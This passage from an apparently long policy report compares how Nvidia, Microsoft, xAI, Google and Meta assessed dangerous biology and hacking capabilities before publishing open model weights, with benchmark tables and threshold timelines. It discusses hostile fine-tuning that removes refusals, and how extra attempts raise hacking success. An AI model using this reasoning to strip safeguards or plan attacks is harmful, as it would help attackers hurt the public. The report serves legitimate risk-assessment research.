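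But "general purpose" and "complex" are close to the wording for the highest score under the broad reading of Nvidia's rules. The card's passages on intended use and bias give no score, so they don't show which reading Nvidia used. Ultra is a better candidate than the 30-billion-parameter Lightning for a score of 5, and so for review by an independent committee.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by another developer in November, uses Ultra and gpt-oss-120b as reference models in tests related to biological weapons. Nvidia can't rely on rivals to make such comparisons before it publishes a model, but later comparisons may show how much a release added.

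### Why speed matters to an attacker

Nvidia promotes the Nemotron models largely on speed. It claims that Nano generates text up to 3.3 times as fast as similar open models and scores higher than gpt-oss-20b on popular benchmarks. Most users will simply pay less for computing, but a faster model also makes repeated hacking attempts cheaper. Wallace and colleagues had estimated that gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts to solve most professional hacking challenges.

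Their formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a single attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and α is 0.5, so the model often repeats its mistakes. Suppose also that an attacker can make 100 attempts with an ordinary model and 330 with a faster one that is no more skilled.

- 100 attempts: 100 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 65 per cent
- 330 attempts: 100 × (1 − 0.9^18.2) = 85 per cent

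The exponents are the square roots of 100 and 330. The faster model solves 20 percentage points more of the challenges for the same money, although it would score the same on any test that gives each model the same number of attempts. OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at the professional challenges. For an open model, comparing results on a fixed budget might be fairer.

### From a data centre to a home computer

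Running Ultra at full precision takes at least sixteen H100 processors or eight of the newer H200s, according to Hugging Face's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-BF16*. The reason is memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up

550 billion × 2 bytes = 1,100 gigabytes.

This limits casual misuse of Ultra. But Nvidia distilled Super VL from Ultra, and designed Bolt to bring Super VL's kind of abilities to personal computers. The larger Bolt model stores its parameters at about two bits each:

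74 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 18.5 gigabytes.

That leaves a few gigabytes to spare on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which many people already own for games. Bolt is surely weaker than Ultra, since distilling and compressing a model usually make it less capable. Still, in less than five months Nvidia went from a model that needs a rack of processors to a related one that runs at home.

A developer that had found Ultra to be below a threshold after hostile fine-tuning could presume that Bolt is safe. This argument would be stronger than Google's for Gemma 3, because the tested model would be both larger and open. The developer would still need to check any capabilities the smaller models had gained, which for Super VL and Bolt include accepting images and video as well as text.

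OpenAI had cited gpt-oss's inability to see images as a reason to be less concerned about it helping with laboratory work. Super VL has about as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b but can see images. A tester could give it all of SecureBio's virology questions, including those that OpenAI had to leave out for gpt-oss. A novice could also show it a photograph of a failed experiment, which is probably easier than describing the failure.

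Nvidia wants customers to modify these models. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presents them as a foundation that organisations can customise with local data and run on infrastructure they control. Testing a Nemotron model only as shipped would therefore miss how Nvidia expects even honest customers to use it.

### Nemotron 4 and the Model Risk Bench

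On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it planned to release Nemotron 4 Super, the first model of its next generation, in early 2027. It also introduced the Model Risk Bench, a set of tests companies can use to examine a model's risks. If a company doesn't like the results, it can apply safeguards, including further training, and test again.

Malicious fine-tuning has the same basic steps but trains the model to be dangerous, so Nvidia could presumably use much of the same equipment to do it and measure the result. The bench as announced is for businesses choosing and adapting models, and it covers areas such as cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* mentions sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), code security and harmful behaviours. Neither list includes chemical or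 biological weapons, though Nvidia doesn't claim that its list is complete. Customers also test a model only after it has been published.

Nvidia is building Nemotron 4 with outside partners who contribute data and expertise, and cybersecurity companies recently joined them. Their data could make the model better at defending computers, but many of the same skills are useful for attacking them. OpenAI could apply its gpt-oss test results to the safeguard models because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data when training them. If Nvidia trains Nemotron 4 on its new partners' data, it won't be able to apply Nemotron 3's hacking results to the new model in the same way, even if it tested Nemotron 3 thoroughly.

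The announcement also contains limited evidence about fine-tuning. Nvidia's partners, including the security company CrowdStrike, reported accuracy improvements of up to 60 per cent after adapting the new model to their own work, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's extra training in biology and hacking had added only a few points to gpt-oss.

The two results aren't directly comparable. The 60 per cent is the best figure from a product launch, and the partners may have started from a low score on a narrow task, whereas OpenAI started with a model already heavily trained in the relevant skills. But the partners' figure is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning always adds little, because the gain seems to depend on how much a model has already been trained on the task. It would be worth knowing whether Nemotron 4 has any dangerous skill in which it has had as little training as in the partners'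 tasks.

At the same event, Nvidia announced CodonFM 5B, an open biology model that helps researchers develop medicines. It has five times as many parameters as its predecessor. Developers would need different tests for a specialised model like this, because question-and-answer tests such as ProtocolQA suit chatbots.

### Microsoft adds vision to Phi-4

On 4 March 2026, Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open model that can interpret images such as scientific charts. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026) reports that Microsoft built it by combining Phi-4 Reasoning, which it had released in April 2025, with SigLIP-2, an existing model that turns images into numbers a language model can use.

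The new model can reason about an image and give advice on it, which neither SigLIP-2 nor Phi-4 Reasoning can do alone, so separate tests of the two parts would not cover the combination. With fifteen billion parameters, the model probably can't store much specialist knowledge of pathogens, so the extra risk in biology is likely to be small. The risk would be larger if a user gave the model good reference material, since reasoning would then matter more than memory.

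Under the framework Microsoft had revised the month before, a model of this size would not ordinarily qualify for a deeper assessment, and adding vision alone doesn't change that. The rule about repeating an assessment when risks change could apply only if Phi-4 Reasoning had already had a deeper assessment.

### xAI publishes an old flagship

xAI took a different approach from the other developers. It released the weights of a model that had been its best, after replacing it with a better one. In August 2025 the company published Grok 2.5, which its owner, Elon Musk, called "our best model last year". He said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, as Ha (2025), in *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*, reported.

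An old flagship has some advantages over a small new model. The public has already used it for months, so the developer has a record of how people tried to misuse it. OpenAI had no such record for gpt-oss. The model is also likely to be large. Grok 2.5 is a download of more than 500 gigabytes and needs eight processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to All Things How. (Eight times 40 is only 320, so those processors must be running it in a compressed form.)

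Newer models may also have surpassed Grok 2.5. By August 2025, people could already download DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss. An attacker with enough equipment to run Grok 2.5 could have run gpt-oss-120b on one processor. Releasing Grok 2.5 therefore probably added little risk.

However, the record of misuse comes from a hosted service, where the developer could watch and ban users, so it probably understates what people would do with private copies. Tests from the model's launch also go out of date as supporting software and fine-tuning methods improve. For a small new model, a developer can point to a stronger flagship that it has tested and found to be below a threshold, but an old flagship was the strongest model when it launched, so somebody has to have tested it directly.

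If a company always publishes its best model a year after launch, it will publish a model above a threshold about a year after its flagship first crosses it. The model will be just as capable as it was at launch. At that point, the company would have to either stop publishing its old flagships or argue that rivals had already released something as dangerous.

Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial answers, which xAI then fixed. xAI can't do the same for downloaded copies of Grok 2.5.

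The licence forbids using Grok 2.5 to train or improve other models, according to All Things How. Ha quotes an engineer who described some of its terms as "anti-competitive". These terms mainly protect xAI's business. They may deter companies, but they would not deter somebody planning a serious crime. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*, which lists the same release under a shorter name, records no information about the training data, so outsiders can't check whether xAI filtered out anything hazardous.

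### xAI's framework and open weights

xAI had updated its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, only days before the release. xAI (2025) describes the document as covering significant risks from the "development, deployment, and release" of models such as Grok. On a natural reading, this includes publishing weights, although companies also use "release" for the launch of a closed product. The framework is concerned with malicious use and loss of control, and xAI presents quantitative thresholds for managing them.

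The company replaced it with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 31 December 2025. xAI (2025) there divides the behaviour it tests into three groups:

- abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks
- concerning propensities, such as a tendency to deceive the user
- dual-use capabilities, such as skill at hacking

xAI explains that different behaviours affect different risks. Better hacking skills make a rogue AI more dangerous, for example, but hardly change the risk of bioterrorism. xAI (2026) kept the three groups in the version of 30 June 2026.

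The division helps in assessing open weights because publishing them affects each group differently. Low abuse potential matters a good deal in a hosted model, but an attacker can remove it from a downloaded one. Fine-tuning can also change a model's propensities, for better or worse. Only the third group limits what an attacker can do with a downloaded model, and further training can raise that limit. A developer would therefore underestimate the risk of publishing the weights if it added up the results from all three groups, or let a strong result in the first offset a weak one in the third.

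### The releases compared

In the table, "not established" means the developer may or may not have run such a test or published its reasoning. The first row gives the original gpt-oss assessment for comparison.

| Release | Tested as shipped | Tested after hostile modification | Compared with other open models | Reviewed from outside | Reasoning published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Yes | Yes, in biology and hacking | Yes, in biology | Yes, on method | Yes, at length |
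| gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) | Yes, for refusals, jailbreaks and bias | No new test reported; OpenAI relied on gpt-oss | Only with gpt-oss | ROOST helped test the product | Yes, in two sentences |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | Not established for dangerous skills | Not established | Yes, on general ability and speed | Not established | Not established |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Yes, for bias; not established for dangerous skills | Not established | Yes, on general ability and speed | Not established | Not established |
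| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Bolt (October 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B (March 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

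## 2026: Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer while closed flagships crossed thresholds

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Meta released Muse Glimmer in August. Muse Glimmer and the largest Gemma 4 model each have about 30 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer. Both companies keep stronger models closed. Google published no dangerous-capability results for Gemma 4. Meta published six biology and chemistry scores for Muse Glimmer and ran the same tests on Gemma 4 for comparison. Meta's results are therefore the most useful public figures on Gemma 4's knowledge of dangerous biology.

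Meanwhile, OpenAI's closed flagships went from below High to Critical in cybersecurity. So in cybersecurity, being weaker than the flagship is no longer decent evidence that an open model is below a threshold.

### Gemma 4: content safety without scores

Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Google again published pre-trained versions alongside the instruction-tuned ones. It released the weights on 2 April and the technical report three months later, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. Outsiders therefore could not check Google's safety reasoning before the release became irreversible.

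In the model card *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind writes that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". It lists what the evaluations were meant to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no figures for either.

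Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contains no results on chemical or biological knowledge, hacking, self-copying or persuasion. It doesn't mention Critical Capability Levels or any version of the model that Google had fine-tuned to be dangerous. Google writes that it balanced development speed with targeted testing while upholding its Frontier Safety Framework, but cites the framework's 2024 announcement, even though version 3.0 had been in force for six months when the weights came out.

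Google reports more fully on its closed models. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, it published a separate report under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, with findings for each area of danger. The framework now includes an inherent risk assessment step, which would be the natural place to discuss a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The Gemma 4 report has no equivalent.

"The same evaluations" could include Gemini's dangerous-capability tests, in which case Google has results for Gemma 4 that would answer most of the obvious questions and chose not to publish them. It could also mean only the content-safety tests, in which case the claim covers much less than many readers would assume. The second reading fits the card better, since the list that follows contains only content categories.

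Google tested all the models without safety filters, which is the right choice for an open release because people who download a model can run it without them. But the tested models still had their trained refusals. Kili Technology writes that fine-tuning Gemma erodes its safety training, and that the erosion increases with the size of the add-on being trained.

Google also left out its earlier argument that another Gemma model would have a negligible effect on overall risk. This is a little surprising, because the argument had become easier to make. When Gemma 3 came out, the only open model with a higher Chatbot Arena rating was DeepSeek-R1. By 19 June 2026, seven entries for open models were rated above Gemma 4 31B, all of them for models with at least 744 billion parameters.

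### What the switch to Apache 2.0 removed

Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms of use, which banned a list of harmful uses and required anyone who passed on the model, or a modified version, to impose the same bans. Google also reserved the right to restrict uses that it believed broke the terms. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the model can be used for. People who redistribute the model mainly have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed.

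The licence change makes almost no difference to someone planning a biological attack, who is unlikely to be deterred by a contract, but it could matter for less serious misuse. Under the old terms, Google could have told a hosting site that a Gemma fine-tuned to write malware violated the licence, and asked the site to remove it. With Gemma 4, Google has to rely on the site's own rules or on the law. Google therefore gave up a little influence over removal by hosting sites, which is one of the few barriers to misuse left after a model is published.

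Businesses get a licence their lawyers already know, and Google can't tighten it later for copies already released. Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer, as OpenAI had for gpt-oss.

### Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b

The table compares Gemma 4 31B with its predecessor and with the model that OpenAI had tested as an attacker would. Each developer reported its own scores, so small gaps may come from differences in test settings.

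| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 84.3% | 80.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions in many fields) | Not given | 19.5% | 14.9% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 110 | 2150 | 2463 |

Gemma 4 31B has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, yet it did better on both sets of knowledge questions and worse only at programming contests. OpenAI had considered gpt-oss-120b capable enough to justify testing it with malicious fine-tuning in biology and hacking. Judging by these scores, Google had about as much reason to test Gemma 4 the same way.

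Google's earlier reasoning supports the same conclusion. Google repeated its weapons-knowledge test for Gemma 3 because the model's science scores had improved, although its score on graduate-level questions had risen by only about 8 points. That score rose by about 42 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

General scores like these are a good reason to run a dangerous-capability test, but they can't replace one. Codeforces problems are self-contained and clearly stated, with a right answer, while an attacker has to explore an unfamiliar system, keep track of what has failed, and decide when to change course. gpt-oss-120b had the higher Codeforces rating of the two, but it completed none of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided.

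Gemma 4's improvement on longer tasks may therefore matter more than its programming rating. On Terminal Bench Hard, where a model completes tasks on a computer's command line, the score rose from 4 per cent for Gemma 3 to 36 per cent for Gemma 4 31B. On a simulated retail service desk, where the model must use tools over many steps, it rose from 6.6 to 86.4 per cent. Both benchmarks test the general skills that gpt-oss lacked, and improving them could make Gemma 4 better at hacking than one would expect from its Codeforces rating. Google could have checked this by rerunning the hacking challenges it had used on Gemma 2.

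### Muse Glimmer: outside Meta's framework, assessed anyway

Meta, long known for its open Llama models, released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). In August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from Muse Spark.

Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, succeeds its Frontier AI Framework and sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to carrying out a specific catastrophic scenario. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk, the framework prescribes further measures. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the company's standards apply to both open and closed frontier models.

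According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Muse Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework therefore did not require Meta to assess it. Microsoft's and Nvidia's rules have the same weakness. In Meta's case, the standard of comparison is the company's own flagship.

Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" in three areas. It based the chemical and biological rating on tests. It inferred the cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had received the same rating in both areas. Meta labeled its assumptions more clearly than most developers do.

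Meta could not have inferred Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological rating in the same way. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that Muse Spark's abilities in this area were likely "high risk" before safeguards. A model weaker than Muse Spark could still be high risk, so Meta had to test Muse Glimmer directly.

The cybersecurity inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Meta built Muse Glimmer for long autonomous tasks and trained it to diagnose errors and retry when a tool fails. Giving up too early was one of the faults that limited gpt-oss at hacking. A model can be weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 overall and still be better at persisting with an attack. Meta could have settled the question with little effort by running a few automated hacking challenges.

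The inference may also not hold for long. When Meta released the closed Muse Spark 1.1 in July, it wrote in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that the model's capabilities remained moderate or lower in loss of control, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to that level in all areas. The wording suggests that Muse Spark 1.1 may have needed safeguards in cybersecurity as well as biology. If so, a future small model that surpasses Muse Spark 1.0 will need its own hacking tests.

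Meta's card describes no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version of Muse Glimmer, though Meta published the full-precision weights partly so that people could fine-tune them. Some of Meta's ordinary safety tests ran the model with filters on prompts and answers, which users can leave out. Google tested Gemma 4 without filters, which was the better choice in this respect.

### Biology scores for Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4

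The first three tests in the table are from SecureBio, and OpenAI had also used them for gpt-oss. WMDP is the hazardous-knowledge benchmark that Nvidia names in its risk document. All scores are percentages. The last column gives the scores for gpt-oss-120b after OpenAI's full malicious fine-tuning, taken from the second-hand summary cited earlier.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned |
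|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 48.8 |
| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 53.6 |
| Virology | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 36.4 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | Not given |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | Not given |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | Not comparable |

Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 80.2 per cent on ProtocolQA and OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2 per cent, but the two results are probably not comparable. OpenAI had rewritten the questions so that models had to explain the error in their own words, whereas Meta apparently used the original multiple-choice version, which is much easier.

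Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was roughly in line with models of its size and strictly weaker than larger open models, and so was unlikely to enable new threats. The table supports this argument about marginal risk, since Kimi K3 did better on all six tests. But Kimi K3 led by only 1.7 points on ProtocolQA, which tests laboratory troubleshooting, the skill that had kept gpt-oss below High. Meta also tested the practical obstacles that would stop a real attacker, and the rating was again moderate or lower. That result bears on absolute risk, so Meta's case did not depend entirely on the existence of Kimi K3.

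Gemma 4 31B was the strongest of the three small models on four of the six tests. It also scored higher than the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on all three SecureBio tests, though by less than half a point on human pathogens. The comparison is rough because OpenAI gave gpt-oss only the virology questions that didn't need images, and Meta may have used different settings. Still, OpenAI had worked hard to make a much larger model as dangerous as it could in biology, and eight months later Google released one that apparently contained at least as much biological knowledge.

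This doesn't show that Gemma 4 has reached High. The verdict on gpt-oss depended mainly on written troubleshooting questions, and neither Google nor Meta has published Gemma 4's scores on that kind of test. Gemma 4 might fail them as badly as gpt-oss did, but we can't tell from what Google has published. Unlike gpt-oss, Gemma 4 can also take a photograph of a failed experiment as input.

Meta's figures also show that general science scores predict this skill poorly. Of the three small models Meta compared, Muse Glimmer came last on GPQA Diamond, where the scores were within 2.2 points of one another, but first on ProtocolQA, where they were 11.1 points apart. A developer who ranked the models by GPQA would have considered Muse Glimmer the least worrying.

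### From below High to Critical in thirteen months

In August 2025, OpenAI judged that even its most capable models were below High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 1 September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below the High threshold because it was no better at hacking than o3, but being weaker than GPT-6 Astra doesn't show that a model is below High.

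A developer can still use an older model as the reference, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.0. This works if the older model was tested thoroughly and the new one is weaker at the dangerous task. But small models are overtaking the old references. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 69.1 per cent in OpenAI's tests, while Meta reports 76.0 per cent for Muse Glimmer, which fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The benchmark doesn't measure hacking, but given these scores, it would be hard to argue that Muse Glimmer must be below High because o3 was.

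### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta also published the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) emphasises that it runs on desktop computers, though it needs two of Apple's most powerful ones. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), the model derives from Muse Spark 1.2, while the stronger Muse Wonder models remain closed.

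This is a much harder case than Muse Glimmer, because Meta had rated the original Muse Spark as acceptable only in a particular setting. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that reasons for longer, tied the "moderate or lower" rating to the model's use as a chat interface within Meta AI. The rating also depended partly on refusals. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, Muse Spark scored 98.0, compared with 61.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who downloads an open version can run it outside the chat interface and train it to stop refusing.

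Meta gave the open model additional safety training for this reason, and said it passed release criteria derived from the company's "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", as Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported. This framework may be a new document or a new name for the old one. An attacker can undo this training too. If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable in biology as the original, Meta has published weights that it would probably have rated high risk without safeguards, unless it made the open version less capable or found that the original rating was too cautious.

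Meta can still argue that Muse Spark Open adds little marginal risk. According to Arab 48, Kimi K3 scored 85 on one programming test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, although Muse Spark Open led on a test of choosing and using tools. If Kimi K3 is also better at biology, an attacker gains little from Muse Spark Open. OpenAI had made a similar comparison for gpt-oss, but only after finding that the model was below its threshold.

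### When might a small open model reach High?

Published scores allow only a rough estimate of how long a small open model takes to match a closed flagship. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On Meta's figures for SWE-bench Verified, Gemma 4 31B came within 3 points of o3's score a year later, and Muse Glimmer had passed it after 16 months. Google's smallest Gemma 4, which can run on a phone, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 released 13 months before it. A lag of 12 to 16 months therefore seems a fair guess for models that run at home.

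Large open models follow closed ones faster. Meta published Muse Spark Open about six months after launching the first closed Muse Spark. The table adds these lags to the dates when OpenAI first treated a closed model as having reached each level.

| Assumed lag | High in biology (ChatGPT agent, July 2025) | High in cybersecurity (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
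|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (large open models) | January 2026 | August 2026 | March 2027 |
| 12 months (small open models) | July 2026 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| 16 months (small open models) | November 2026 | June 2027 | January 2028 |

The estimate assumes that:

- dangerous skills spread to small models as quickly as general ones
- OpenAI's dates mark the real crossings, although it acted partly as a precaution
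- nobody makes the open model more dangerous by fine-tuning it
- developers keep publishing their best small models

The first assumption is weakest in biology, where less factual knowledge probably slows small models down. Meta's tests also put Muse Glimmer at moderate or lower in August 2026. The biology column is therefore not evidence that small open models had reached High by November, but it does mean that a developer releasing one can no longer treat the possibility as remote.

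The cybersecurity column deserves more weight because hacking depends more on reasoning and persistence, and small models have been getting better at both quickly. If the lag is about a year, a model that runs on a home computer could reach High in the first half of 2027.

Other measures would give other lags. On Chatbot Arena in June 2026, Gemma 4 31B was only 57 points behind Claude Fable 5, the top closed model. On the standard formula for such ratings, its expected share of the votes in a direct comparison is

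1 ÷ (1 + 10^(57/400)) = 42 per cent.

Small open models have nearly caught up by that measure. But people voting on chatbot answers seldom ask for anything that only the strongest models can do, so the lag in dangerous skills is surely longer than the lag in votes.

### What developers say they would do

No developer appears to have said publicly what it would do if it found that a small open model had reached High. OpenAI's framework seems to rule out publishing such a model's weights, unless OpenAI invokes its exception for dangerous releases by rivals.

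In the Gemma 4 report, Google promises to share models "only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". It doesn't say how it would weigh them, or whether reaching a Critical Capability Level would be enough to stop a release. Google also commits to monitoring how people use Gemma, though it can hardly monitor copies running on private computers.

On the day Muse Glimmer came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an essay that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define safety criteria for the company's models, according to SiliconANGLE. The criteria that Muse Spark Open met two months later may be the first result of that structure. If Meta published them, outsiders could see whether a model has to stay below a threshold after its refusals are removed, or only has to be no worse than Kimi K3.
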